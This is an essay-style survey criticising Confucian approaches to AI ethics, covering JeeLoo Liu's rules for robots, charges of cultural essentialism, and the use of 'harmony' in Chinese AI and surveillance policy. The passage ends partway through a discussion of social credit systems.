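# Criticisms of Confucian AI ethics: essentialism, hierarchy and state rhetoric

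## What Confucian AI ethics proposes, and whether ancient texts can guide machines

Confucian AI ethics uses ideas from the Confucian tradition to judge, design or govern AI systems and robots. The tradition goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*, and to his later follower Mencius. Critics object that texts that old cannot guide a machine's behavior, and that the approach rests on a false divide between East and West. They also object that its language of harmony serves surveillance and authoritarian rule, and that its social roles entrench hierarchy, above all between men and women.

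The central Confucian virtue is *ren*, humaneness or care for others. People express and train virtue through *li*, ritual and propriety, which includes funerals and sacrifices as well as how to receive a guest or speak to a parent. Harmony (*he*) means fitting different things or people together. In *Analects* 13.23 Confucius contrasts the exemplary person, the *junzi*, who harmonises, with the petty person, who merely agrees. Five relationships serve as models for the rest of social life: parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend. Most are unequal, though Confucians also recognise a duty to object when a superior does wrong, known as remonstrance.

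Scholars disagree about what unifies these ideas. Some read Confucianism as role ethics, in which right conduct means living one's roles (child, parent, teacher, official) well. Others read it as virtue ethics, which centers on cultivating good character. A designer who follows role ethics starts from the robot's job and the people it deals with, while one who follows virtue ethics starts from the traits to build into it.

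The main proposals draw on different Confucian ideas. Pak-Hang Wong argued in 2012 that people should judge technology by its contribution to harmony. According to Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Wong understood harmony as a constant readjustment of relations among people, society and technology. Wong later turned to *li* and to how people treat one another through their devices, in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*. *Rituals and machines* (2019) recommends "ritualizing" machines to counter moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through reliance on technology. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, want robots to rebuke people who make unethical requests, as a good friend would. Kim and Strudler proposed in 2023 that robots should bear rites rather than rights. According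 to Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, they argue that rights set people and machines against each other, while role obligations make them a team.

### From a virtue to a robot's rule

JeeLoo Liu's proposal comes closest to something a programmer could use. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) writes seven rules for artificial moral agents, robots that would make ethical decisions in situations their programmers did not foresee. She does not address the engineering, and she grants that Confucian ethics does not consist of rules, so deriving any from the *Analects* takes "a liberal interpretation".

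Her treatment of loyalty (*zhong*) illustrates her method. She starts with sayings that ministers should serve their ruler with loyalty (3.19) and that Prime Minister Ziwen was loyal, since he took office three times without joy, lost it three times without resentment, and briefed his successor each time (5.19). From these and similar passages she draws the general principle that loyalty attaches to one's role and means doing what that role morally requires. She then turns the principle into a rule, CR1: "A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role." She derives the other six rules in much the same way.

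| Virtue | Rule for the robot | Priority or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (*zhong*) | CR1: fulfil the assigned role | Comes "first and foremost" |
| Reciprocity (*shu*) | CR2: do not inflict on people what they least want | Applies when the robot has other options |
| Trustworthiness (*xin*) | CR3: speak and act in a trustworthy way | "Always" |
| Righteousness (*yi*) | CR4: assess each situation flexibly and decide as fits it best | None stated |
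| Humility (*gong*) | CR5: be humble in demeanour and speech | "Always" |
| Respectfulness (*jing*) | CR6: respect the task and the person addressed | None stated |
| Humaneness (*ren*) | CR7: help people to improve morally; refuse to help with evil projects | The duty to help yields to CR1 and CR2 |

Liu's ranking leaves the four middle rules unordered, so it gives a robot no guidance when trustworthiness conflicts with respectfulness.

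The translation also loses parts of the original ideas. Liu cites *Analects* 14.7 for the point that loyalty to a ruler includes offering him counsel and is not blind obedience, but CR1 omits counsel. Reciprocity changes even more. Confucius tells people not to impose on others what they would not want themselves, which they can apply by consulting their own wishes. A robot has no wishes, so Liu would program it with a scale of human preferences. Its moral judgments would then depend on that scale, which someone has to write. Liu notes that if the scale ranks radical injustice as worse than physical harm, a robot with a suitable role might conceivably join an insurgency.

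Liu's rules give definite answers in some cases. She tests them on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot driving the trolley should pull the lever, because its duty is to cause the least harm. A passing robot should do nothing, and no robot should push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. But Liu also writes that a self-driving car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus, because its role is to keep its driver safe. Both machines drive and follow CR1, but they act differently because Liu gives them different roles, and neither role comes from the *Analects*.

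Choosing which Confucian teachings to use raises a similar difficulty. Liu calls family ethics the core of Confucian ethics but leaves out filial piety, partly because a robot devoted to its designer or adoptive parent could endanger everyone else. The decision is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about safety that she brings to the text. Her scheme now has seven rules, up from three in an earlier version that Zhu and colleagues quote.

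The two proposals also differ on whether robots should scold people. Liu expects humility and respect to rule out robots that are "dismissive, or defiant". Zhu and colleagues cite her rule about moral improvement in support of robots that blame people to their faces, even when this breaks the norm of politeness. In their experiments, participants read or watched an exchange in which a person tells a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers, and the robot asks only which one. Afterwards the participants believed more strongly that destroying it was permissible. This is some evidence that a robot does harm by failing to object, but the reason to blame the person as well as refuse comes from the Confucian idea that friends owe each other help with their character. Liu and Zhu's group draw on the same book but give designers opposite advice on whether this duty outranks humility.

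### A patient refuses medication

Zhu describes a case where the rules are harder to apply. One of a caregiver robot's jobs is to remind a patient to take medication, and the patient refuses. Should the robot put the patient's wellbeing or agency first?

CR1 requires the robot to fulfil its role, but the dispute is over whether that role is only to remind the patient, which it has already done, or to keep the patient well. CR2 probably forbids force, since milder options exist, but its other implications depend on whose preferences the scale records. This patient least wants the pill this morning, whereas people in general may least want the stroke it prevents. CR3 requires trustworthiness, but the patient may be trusting the robot to keep a confidence while the doctor trusts it to report a missed dose. CR3 does not even clearly rule out telling the patient that the pill is a vitamin, because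 Liu rejects a flat ban on lying, arguing that a lie is sometimes more virtuous. CR4 requires the most appropriate decision, which only restates the question. CR5 and CR6 settle the robot's tone. CR7 concerns moral improvement, and Liu limits it to help that someone has explicitly asked for.

The rules exclude the worst conduct but leave the robot to choose among accepting the refusal, trying again to persuade, and telling someone. Zhu concludes that the robot needs "more fundamental moral principles". This is a real concession, because if principles from outside the role decide the hard cases, role ethics can guide the robot only in the easier ones.

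Defenders can fairly answer that other ethical theories, including Aristotle's and Kant's, also fail to give guidance in some cases, so the objection doesn't count for much against Confucian AI ethics in particular. Liu recounts experiments by Alan Winfield and colleagues on a robot that followed a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law, the science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm. When one "human" (played by another robot) headed for a hole, the robot rescued it. When two did, the robot hesitated in almost half the trials and saved neither. *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018) offers eight ways in which technology requires Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist virtues to change, which suggests that Confucian virtues need no more adapting than the others.

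A more distinctively Confucian reply is that the case as stated leaves out most of what matters. Wong adopts the philosopher Joel Kupperman's criticism of "big moment ethics", the habit of studying rare decisions without their context. *Li* governs how people conduct everyday dealings. In *Analects* 2.7 Confucius observes that people feed their dogs and horses too, so feeding one's parents without respect is not filial. By the same reasoning, a robot that delivers the right pill at the right hour can still treat the patient badly, and a designer who takes *li* seriously has plenty to work on before any refusal occurs. This reply seems right, but it leaves open what the robot should do once a courteous request has failed.

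Wong adds that *li* leaves room for exceptions and improvisation. But improvising well takes judgement, and Confucians look to the cultivated person for that. Liu proposes instead that the robot learn from a large databank of what virtuous agents have done or would do. In *Guest editorial*, Ess (2021) summarises a critique of virtue ethics in general by Bastiaan Vanacker, who doubts that new technologies have recognised exemplars to copy. This doubt is weaker for a care robot, which can at least imitate a good nurse, than for a system that ranks posts for a billion people.

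### The exemplary person is not a vessel

Imitating a good nurse may still fall short of what Confucians mean by virtue. In *Analects* 2.12 Confucius says that the *junzi*, or exemplary person, is not a vessel, meaning an implement with one limited use. Seok, who defends Confucian AI, sets out an argument that other scholars draw from this passage. They argue that a program's virtue could only be an installed function, which an exemplary person's virtue is not. On this view, a program may appear virtuous but cannot be a *junzi*, which makes "Confucian AI" an oxymoron.

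A further premise, drawn from the relational side of Confucianism, is that people acquire *ren* and *li* by living as somebody's child, friend or colleague, which an algorithm does not do. Sor-hoon Tan made a similar argument in 2019. According to Seok, Tan claims that current AI lacks human relationality and that its everyday use replaces interactions between people with interactions between people and machines.

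How serious the oxymoron is depends on what the builder promises. Passage 2.12 does not condemn a good vessel. Elsewhere in the *Analects* Confucius calls his disciple Zigong a vessel and, when asked what sort, says a precious one used in sacrifices. CR1, which keeps a robot to its assigned role, is a specification for a vessel, and that is not a flaw. But Liu finishes by recommending the Confucian model because it aims at "superior" beings, and she wants robots that are morally better than their makers. The objection applies to that aim, because a machine that should never look beyond its role is a poor candidate for the kind of person whose judgement extends beyond any single role.

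Seok replies by dropping the idea of virtue as a program. He argues that engineers should let a system take on particular roles, learn to distinguish relationships, and form dispositions by dealing with people as their adviser or companion. Zhu similarly suggests that a companion robot that stays with one elderly person can judge more safely for that person than for others because it has learned their routine. In the medication case, a nurse would want to know whether the habit of refusing was lifelong or recent, and such a robot would have that information.

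Seok's reply is modest. He admits that perfect Confucian virtue in a machine is a very distant goal, and he leaves open whether a computer could have the feeling and inner dedication of the Confucian heart-mind. He answers the objection that machine conduct must consist of fixed rules, but not the objection that it is only appearance. If he is right, Tan's point about replacement gets stronger, because a machine that plays the companion well is more likely to take a human companion's place.

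Today's language models support Seok's case on learning. They learn how to behave from examples and feedback, so the old premise that an AI system just executes moral rules no longer describes the leading systems. But Seok complained in 2024 that ChatGPT and Gemini treat users in a generic and anonymous way. That criticism is now partly out of date, since developers commonly assign a model a role in written instructions, and some assistants remember a user from one conversation to the next.

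Models also give virtuous answers when asked for them. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine model families on a dilemma questionnaire, with 44 valid runs. The mean score for practical wisdom was 90.4 out of 100, and the models' answers were about 90% consistent. The questionnaire tested for Aristotle's virtues, and it can show that a model appears virtuous without showing that it is, so the result doesn't refute a critic who cites 2.12.

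Role conflicts are a closer test. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tested ten language models on 13,914 scenarios involving 65 social roles. In each scenario, the demands of two roles clash, and the benchmark measures how sensitive the model is to the circumstances. The models showed a rigid preference for family and occupational roles. A Confucian might welcome the priority given to family, but not the rigidity. One can write rules for which role usually matters more, but the skill that Seok has in mind, and that CR4 requires, is seeing when the usual order should give way.

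An attempt to make models Confucian through written instructions had a different weakness. *PICACO* (2025) presents a method that searches for the instruction that best aligns a model's answers with several values at once. Its instructions for Confucianism rest on four values: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. These labels also appear in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. The instruction for Gemini 1.5 Flash defines conformity as "adherence to societal norms & laws" and tells the model to avoid divisive language. It doesn't mention a role for the model, a particular relation to the person asking, or remonstrance. Without remonstrance, the harmony it recommends is hard to distinguish from the mere agreement that Confucius ascribes to the petty person. The instruction for another model, o4-mini, requires it to cite at least one law, principle or community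 norm in every reply, a rule that doesn't help it know how to speak to a grieving friend. Liu's rules show the same loss, but these instructions run on working systems.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) objects to the training method, in which developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred ones. The paper, which defends a relational ethics without being specifically Confucian, argues that this method cannot represent relational obligations because obligations are not preferences. That seems too strong, since a rater who knows that the speaker is a nurse can prefer the answer a good nurse would give, and the model can learn from that preference. But the rater does not see the previous six months with the patient, which is when, on Seok's own account, the virtue would form. A fair test of his reply would follow one system and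 one person for a similar period. Until someone runs that test, language models are much stronger evidence for his claim that machines can learn conduct than for his claim that they can learn a relationship.

### Bay's four challenges

Morten Bay's *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology* (2021) criticises the literature on this approach and shifts the focus from the machine to the company that builds it. In Ess's summary, Bay's main targets are Wong and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Bay does not directly advocate against the approach, but he argues that the literature deals insufficiently with four matters: whether the approach is applicable at all, the ethics of collectives, overconfidence about knowledge within technology corporations, and the likelihood that Confucian virtue ethics would amplify that overconfidence. He thinks the drawbacks, including more prediction,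 more collection of personal data and wider inequities, may outweigh the benefits.

The challenge about applicability is the one that the medication case illustrates.

The challenge about collectives matters most to people who regulate companies. Virtue ethics focuses on how individuals cultivate themselves, but corporations, state agencies and platforms make most of the important decisions about technology. Ess reports the argument that a collective may behave badly even if its members cultivate themselves. For example, a firm with considerate engineers could still ship a care robot that reports every missed dose of medication to an insurer.

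Recent Confucian work does reach beyond the individual. Sta. Maria (2025), in *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*, takes from the classic *Great Learning* the idea that a good life extends through widening spheres, which he adapts as the self, relations between persons, politics and the world. He applies this to abuse among players of the online game *League of Legends*. The game ranks players individually but makes them win in teams that change from match to match, so players come to see teammates as temporary means to a higher rank. He proposes game features that would encourage sympathy, respect and harmony. This advice concerns the system and is specific enough to try. However, it may not take Confucianism to see that individual rewards harm a team game, and the advice still needs a company willing to follow it, so Bay's point about corporations still applies.

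The other two challenges concern prediction. In Ess's account, Bay uses Google's statements about AI development as an example of weighing probable benefits against probable harms. This requires deciding what counts as a benefit and then forecasting it, and forecasts often fail. Bay also draws on what the philosopher Karl Popper called the Oedipus effect, in which a prediction helps change the event it predicts. He then examines the Confucian virtue of *zhi*, usually translated as wisdom, and finds that Confucians risk being as overconfident as the corporations.

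Ess suggests humility about one's own knowledge as a remedy, a virtue he finds in an article on interdisciplinary research in the same journal issue. In *Analects* 2.17, Confucius similarly tells a disciple that knowledge means recognising both what one knows and what one does not. This is a good answer to the charge that *zhi* must breed overconfidence, but a weaker one to the worry about companies, because executives who like to think of themselves as wise can choose the more flattering reading of *zhi*.

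## The charge of cultural essentialism and a false East–West divide

Most of the proposals above offer Confucian ideas to designers anywhere. Other writers use Confucianism to explain what East Asians already think about AI, or to argue that the region needs an AI ethics of its own. Critics call this cultural essentialism: treating a culture as one fixed thing whose members share a set of values that explains what they think and do. The reasoning they object to runs as follows:

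1. East Asian societies are Confucian.
2. Confucianism is relational, whereas the West is individualist.
3. So East Asia has, or needs, a different AI ethics.

The conclusion contains two claims. "Has" is about what people believe now, and "needs" is about what would be right for them.

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, largely follow this reasoning, though they describe policy rather than propose a Confucian AI ethics. They compare eight principles from a Chinese government expert committee with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group on AI. Both lists cover fairness, privacy and safety, but the wording differs. The EU says that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee asks developers to reduce prejudice as much as possible. On inclusion, the EU list names groups defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese list refers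 to upgrading industries and narrowing gaps between regions. Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese list to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and harmony, and the European one to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarianism.

The differences in wording are real, but the same paper contains other explanations for them. Fung and Etienne note that many of China's leaders trained in science and engineering, and that AI is part of the country's economic planning. A government that wants an industry to grow will use the word "promote" often, regardless of its officials' views on Confucianism. The emphasis on harmony is also weak evidence of an unbroken inheritance. In the May Fourth Movement of 1919, Chinese reformers rejected "Mr. Confucius" in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", and much later the country's leaders revived harmony as part of the national identity.

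Fung and Etienne also stop short of the strongest conclusion, since they call the two sets of guidelines complementary and want countries to adopt both. But claims like theirs tend to become broader. They write that people in China see AI as a force for good, and the World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) has nearly the same sentence about "Asian cultures".

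### How Confucian is East Asia?

The bioethicists Jecker and Chung (2025), in *Lessons from li*, defend the premise that East Asia is Confucian. They argue that families still pass on Confucian values, even though schools teach less of the tradition and Western influence has grown. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of anyone's view of AI comes from those values.

Chinese philosophers don't share one view of AI. According to Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that look after the elderly threaten the family bonds on which Confucianism rests. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a Daoist can regard AI as one more kind of super-being. The Confucians' apparent alarm is a problem for anyone who attributes Chinese optimism about AI to Confucianism, since committed Confucians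 should then be among the most optimistic. Song still generalises about China and the West, attributing what she sees as a calmer Chinese mood to themes that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism share.

Confucians also disagree with one another. Jecker and Chung ask whether a social robot could be a person, meaning a being with the highest moral worth. On the philosopher Herbert Fingarette's reading of Confucius, a person must act with sincerity and good faith, which rules out current robots. On another scholar's reading, a person is always a "person-in-relations", so a robot might qualify through its relationships with people.

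In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) compares whether people in three countries that writers often group together as Confucian treat AI and robots as tools or partners. The table follows Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

| Country | Official guidance | Culture and practice |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Tools, with humans clearly above machines | Television dramas cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers |
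| China | Mostly tools | Some researchers propose mutual respect between humans and AI, and even privacy for AI; a robot monk has over a million followers |
| Japan | Moving towards tools, but with a vision of humans and robots living together | Strong interest in partners; some broken robot dogs have received religious rites |

The three countries differ too much, as do officials and scriptwriters within the same country, for a shared heritage to settle the question. Japan is nearest to the partner end, which Gal links to Shinto and Buddhist beliefs about spirit in objects, not to Confucianism. Under the ethics code of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, an AI should follow the person with the highest priority or closest relationship when several people are involved. This rule does look Confucian, but Gal sees a conflict between it and national guidelines that tell developers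 to remove social bias, so even Korean institutions disagree. Her placements are based on her reading of policies, films and products, so they show variety but not how many people hold each view.

### Relational East, individualist West

There is some evidence that Westerners are individualistic. Jecker and Chung cite work by Joseph Henrich and colleagues on "WEIRD" people (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), who tend to focus on their own attributes more than on their relationships and roles. But Henrich contrasts WEIRD people with most people who have ever lived. If he is right, Western individualism is the exception, and caring about relationships is not especially Confucian. Sta. Maria grants that Buddhist philosophy and the African tradition of Ubuntu may be relational too.

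Western philosophy also has relational traditions. The ethics of care starts from people's dependence on one another, and some writers call it relational ethics. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, adds Martha Nussbaum's work on the flourishing of animals to a list of Western sources for a more relational view. When Jecker and Chung compare East and West on robots, they use Kant and the utilitarians to represent the West, and these tie moral worth to reason or to the capacity to suffer. They would have found a smaller gap if they had included the ethics of care on the Western side.

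Published AI principles also overlap a good deal. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, note that the Beijing AI Principles call for respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, interprets the keywords of a database of more than 100 sets of principles and finds ten recurring themes, including fairness, transparency and accountability. He also notes that many of these documents cite or echo one another, so some of the agreement may be the result of borrowing.

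The same ethical terms can mean different things to different people. Hongladarom and Bandasak, in *Non-western AI ethics guidelines*, tried to survey every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai. They found distinctive cultural elements beneath the Western wording. Many of the guidelines, for example, include the instruction "Be ethical" without specifying what that involves. People from different contexts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) also understood privacy, fairness and transparency differently. Shared wording is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it first appears. But the differences in meaning need not divide East from West. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that the United States and Europe differ on both the concept of privacy and the law protecting it.

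### Does East Asia have, or need, a different AI ethics?

Fung and Etienne cite opinion surveys to show that Asians are more hopeful about AI. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of respondents in Singapore called AI a good thing for society, as did 69% in South Korea, 67% in India, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan, compared with 37% in France. Another study surveyed people in Germany, China and the United Kingdom using the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale. The Chinese participants scored highest on acceptance and lowest on fear, though Fung and Etienne do not give the size of the differences.

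They report both results by country and cite no measure of Confucian values from either survey. A national difference alone does not show a Confucian cause. India has no significant Confucian tradition, yet it falls between South Korea and Taiwan. Whatever makes Indians hopeful about AI, perhaps economic growth, could also make South Koreans hopeful. Fung and Etienne suggest that Confucian respect for authority supports trust in government, which supports optimism about AI. But they also report that the Japanese trust their government less than Germans trust theirs and are still fairly optimistic about AI, probably because they are used to robots in factories and health care.

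The nearest thing to a measure of Confucian values in their paper is a finding by the political scientist Doh Chull Shin. Using the Asian Barometer Survey, he found that most people in East Asian countries with a Confucian tradition lean towards "paternalistic meritocracy", or rule by capable leaders who look after the people. That finding is about politics, not AI. A proper test would measure each respondent's Confucian values, then check whether those values predict attitudes to AI within each country and whether accounting for them shrinks the gap between countries. The surveys also all predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence of how people now feel about chatbots.

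Researchers have begun to apply the same contrast to chatbots. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the contrast between liberalism and Confucianism to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek with Gemini and ChatGPT, but calls such distinctions "neither absolute nor static". This caution is sensible because, if DeepSeek gives different answers, the reason could be its training data, its developer's policies or Chinese regulation.

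Privacy is the usual example of a deep difference in values. Fung and Etienne say that Chinese citizens readily accept state access to their data, and trace this to a Confucian habit of trusting the heads of state and family. But Hongladarom (2021), in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, describes a similar deference in Thailand, which is mainly Buddhist. Traditionally, powerful Thais had more privacy than others. Many Thais now see privacy as a right for everyone, which Hongladarom connects with the youth protests of 2020. An engineer who had built "Thai values" into a system a generation earlier would have sided with the powerful on a question Thais were about to dispute among themselves. This seems to me the best reason to reject the step from "has" to "needs".

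ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues write about cooperation between regions and do not criticise Confucian AI ethics as such. They argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. For example, many in the West believe that China is lax about data privacy, but its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect users' data. Chinese observers often take the United States to represent the whole West. The paper also argues that people can agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them, as Buddhists and Western liberals can on human rights. Wong has objected that such shared norms may be too thin to guide anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier when several traditions justify it independently. This answers the objection for specific rules, such as a ban on selling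 patients' records, but not for a bare instruction to respect privacy.

Their evidence is a set of examples and a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, so it cannot show how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. They accept that deep disagreements remain over the relationship between individual, society and state. The app bans don't address that disagreement because they restrain companies, while Fung and Etienne's point was that the Chinese state keeps its own access to the data.

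### The defenders' replies

Giving up the contrast between East and West could do harm if it left Western ideas as the default. Jecker and Chung call the present situation an epistemic injustice, meaning that Western views get too much credibility and East Asian ones too little. They cite a count of 4,029 articles published in nine bioethics journals between 1990 and 2003, 59% of which came from the United States. They also criticize the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health for putting autonomy first among its six principles and neglecting people's relationships, including those with AI. They want international guidelines that treat several traditions as equals.

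Jecker and Chung address the essentialism charge, citing Amartya Sen on the diversity within East Asia and Jing-Bao Nie on the danger of reinforcing stereotypes. They answer that they are working at a high level of abstraction and "glossing over many nuances". I don't find this convincing, because whether the generalisation is true depends on those nuances. Treating Confucianism as the East Asian view would also create a new injustice towards people in the region who hold other views. Checketts and Chan (2025), in *Social and Ethical Considerations of AI in East Asia and Beyond*, collect papers from a Hong Kong conference that include Daoist and Christian reflections on AI as well as Confucian ones.

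A narrower version of the argument survives the charge of essentialism. Confucian scholars have arguments that bear on AI, and committees that ignore these scholars treat them unfairly. Accepting this doesn't require any belief about the values of East Asians in general.

Sta. Maria comes close to this narrower position. He takes inspiration from Confucianism but works within a framework of equal human dignity and rights. He gives three reasons for including non-Western philosophy. The first, that people outside the West may find purely Western ideas harder to relate to, is open to the essentialism charge. The second is fairness to neglected traditions, and the third is that those traditions contain useful ideas. For example, on Sta. Maria's reading, Aristotle held that human nature is morally neutral, which makes it hard to see how anyone comes to want virtue for its own sake. Mencius's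 answer is that people are born with moral inclinations they can cultivate, and philosophers can assess this idea without knowing what people in China think.

Sta. Maria takes his framework from Hongladarom's reading of Ess. In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (2020), Ess defends ethical pluralism, the view that cultures can share a norm and interpret it differently. He rejects relativism partly because it is contradictory to demand tolerance from everyone while denying that any norm applies to everyone. Hongladarom adds that the shared norms are the ones on which the world now broadly agrees. He also agrees with Wong that cultural difference must not become an excuse for repression. Hongladarom's version is weak because it makes norms depend on what currently prevails. If most of the world still treated privacy as a privilege of rank, that would be the shared norm. Sta. Maria sees this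 danger and says that Hongladarom's reading comes too close to relativism.

Coeckelbergh and Younas look for common ground through dialogue. Coeckelbergh wants people from different cultures to work out shared principles together and keep revising them, though he doubts that nationalist governments will allow it. Younas rejects the idea that each culture contains a separate moral system and argues that values emerge when cultures meet. Both proposals are attractive, but each repeats the old East–West contrast. Coeckelbergh illustrates cultural difference with individual privacy in Europe and collective harmony in East Asia. Younas writes that fairness may come from rights in the West, harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law.

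### A useful idea or a regional value

I think offering "a useful idea from this tradition" mostly avoids the charge of essentialism that defeats claims about "what East Asians value", because it doesn't generalize about a population. Sta. Maria discusses an example of Wong's in which Jack and Bob use the same online job board. The algorithm classifies their profiles as similar, so when Jack searches for jobs below his abilities, Bob starts to see worse advertisements too. Wong concludes that Jack has some responsibility for how his searches affect people like Bob, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on the culture in which it is made.

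Under this defence, the idea has to succeed on its merits, and calling it Confucian adds no authority. A company can't cite the idea as proof that a product suits Korean customers. Writers can also essentialise the tradition instead of the people, by presenting one reading of Confucius as the Confucian view of robots when scholars disagree.

The case of the patient who refuses medication shows the practical difference. Suppose she lives in Seoul. If the robot's makers program it to tell her son about the refusal because they assume Korean families are Confucian, they replace her wishes with a stereotype. They could instead draw on the Confucian idea that a patient's family may have a stake in her care, and have the robot ask patients in Seoul and Paris alike, before any dispute arises, whom they would want it to tell.

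## Harmony as a justification for surveillance and state control

A government can also cite a tradition in place of an argument, and unlike a company it has police. Critics say that the Chinese state does this with harmony, the ideal by which Wong first proposed to judge technology. The charge combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Chinese officials talk about harmony while they watch citizens.
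- This talk makes citizens accept being watched.
- Confucian ideas themselves support this kind of rule.

The claims about officials and citizens concern Chinese policy. Only the claim about Confucian ideas counts directly against Confucian AI ethics.

### From a soup to a slogan

The *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle that became a Confucian classic, uses a soup to explain the contrast that *Analects* 13.23 draws between harmony and sameness. When a duke remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him, his minister Yan Ying replies that the courtier merely agrees. Yan Ying says that harmony is like a soup in which a cook balances fish or meat with vinegar, salt and plums, while mere agreement is like seasoning water with more water. He adds that when a ruler approves a flawed plan, a good minister points out the flaw.

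Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the mid-2000s. The programme responded to real grievances, including the gap between rich and poor, but censors were also deleting online criticism. Internet users began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonised". Many wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same as "harmony" in Mandarin. These users were accusing officials of passing off sameness as harmony, much as Yan Ying accused the courtier.

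The modern Chinese term for harmony, *hexie*, entered AI policy in 2019. It appears in two of three sets of AI ethics principles that government institutions approved. The Beijing AI Principles include "harmony and cooperation", which concerns joint work on governance, from the academic to the international level. The science ministry's Governance Principles include "harmony and friendliness" and mention both societal security and human rights.

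Critics of Chinese policy call these documents contradictory because their drafters promise AI that serves all of humanity, yet the authorities have used AI to profile and detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from the Berlin research institute MERICS, explains that China's leaders see no contradiction because they rank security and stability above individual rights, and the Party claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. MERICS also suspects that talk of human-machine harmony may be meant to prepare people for more monitoring, but it doesn't consider every use of the word insincere. Zeng Yi, a scientist who helped to draft several of the official documents, based his own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles on Chinese philosophy, and MERICS credits many Chinese researchers with a sincere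 wish to make AI beneficial.

### What the texts of 2025 and 2026 invoke

*Geopolitics* (2025) interprets Chinese industrial plans from 2015 and 2017 as part of a model that puts social harmony above individual liberty. Newer texts rely more openly on Party doctrine. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through the economy. Its opening section names Xi Jinping Thought as the guide and sets the goal of "human-computer coordination". The section does not mention Confucius, harmony or traditional culture.

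In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The draft proposed that companies train them on data that fit socialist core values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Their article on training data still includes socialist core values but not traditional culture, according to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The regulator seems to have dropped the phrase, though the summary may simply have omitted it. In any case, the phrase would have covered Daoism and Buddhism as well as Confucianism.

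A Confucian could still endorse some of the final rules. Article 8 forbids providers from fostering emotional dependency or damaging users' real relationships. It also bans content that violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. The regulator apparently did not need Confucian vocabulary to protect relationships or police opinion.

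Harmony remains in policy, however, as one of the twelve socialist core values that the Party has promoted since 2012. A company that trains a chatbot to respect those values also trains it to respect harmony as the Party defines it. In *China’s Civilizational AI Project*, Laruelle argues that the Party claims to fuse Confucian harmony, Daoist cosmology and Marxism into a single Chinese theory of modernity. That description fits the Party's wider story about Chinese civilisation better than it fits these AI texts. Laruelle also notes that "new quality productive forces", a phrase in the State Council's plan, is a specifically Marxist term.

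Talk of harmony accompanies surveillance in China, most visibly in the 2019 principles, but this doesn't prove much because surveillance also grows without such talk. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026), a commentary critical of Chinese policy, also describes British police buying facial recognition systems and American authorities using AI to find undocumented immigrants.

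### Does the language of harmony win consent?

In a four-country survey, *Facial Recognition* (2020), 52% of Chinese respondents supported surveillance by their government and 16% opposed it. Confucian culture may not explain this support, since Britain was not far behind at 44%, ahead of Germany (34%) and the United States (31%). China and Britain differed much more in trust, with 61% of Chinese respondents trusting government institutions a lot, compared with 10% in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a pollster.

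In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested how information changes support for social credit systems, which local governments use to reward and punish people according to their "trustworthiness". By 2018, 43 cities had pilot systems. Most were data-sharing platforms that made limited use of advanced algorithms, but being blacklisted could keep someone off trains or out of a government job.

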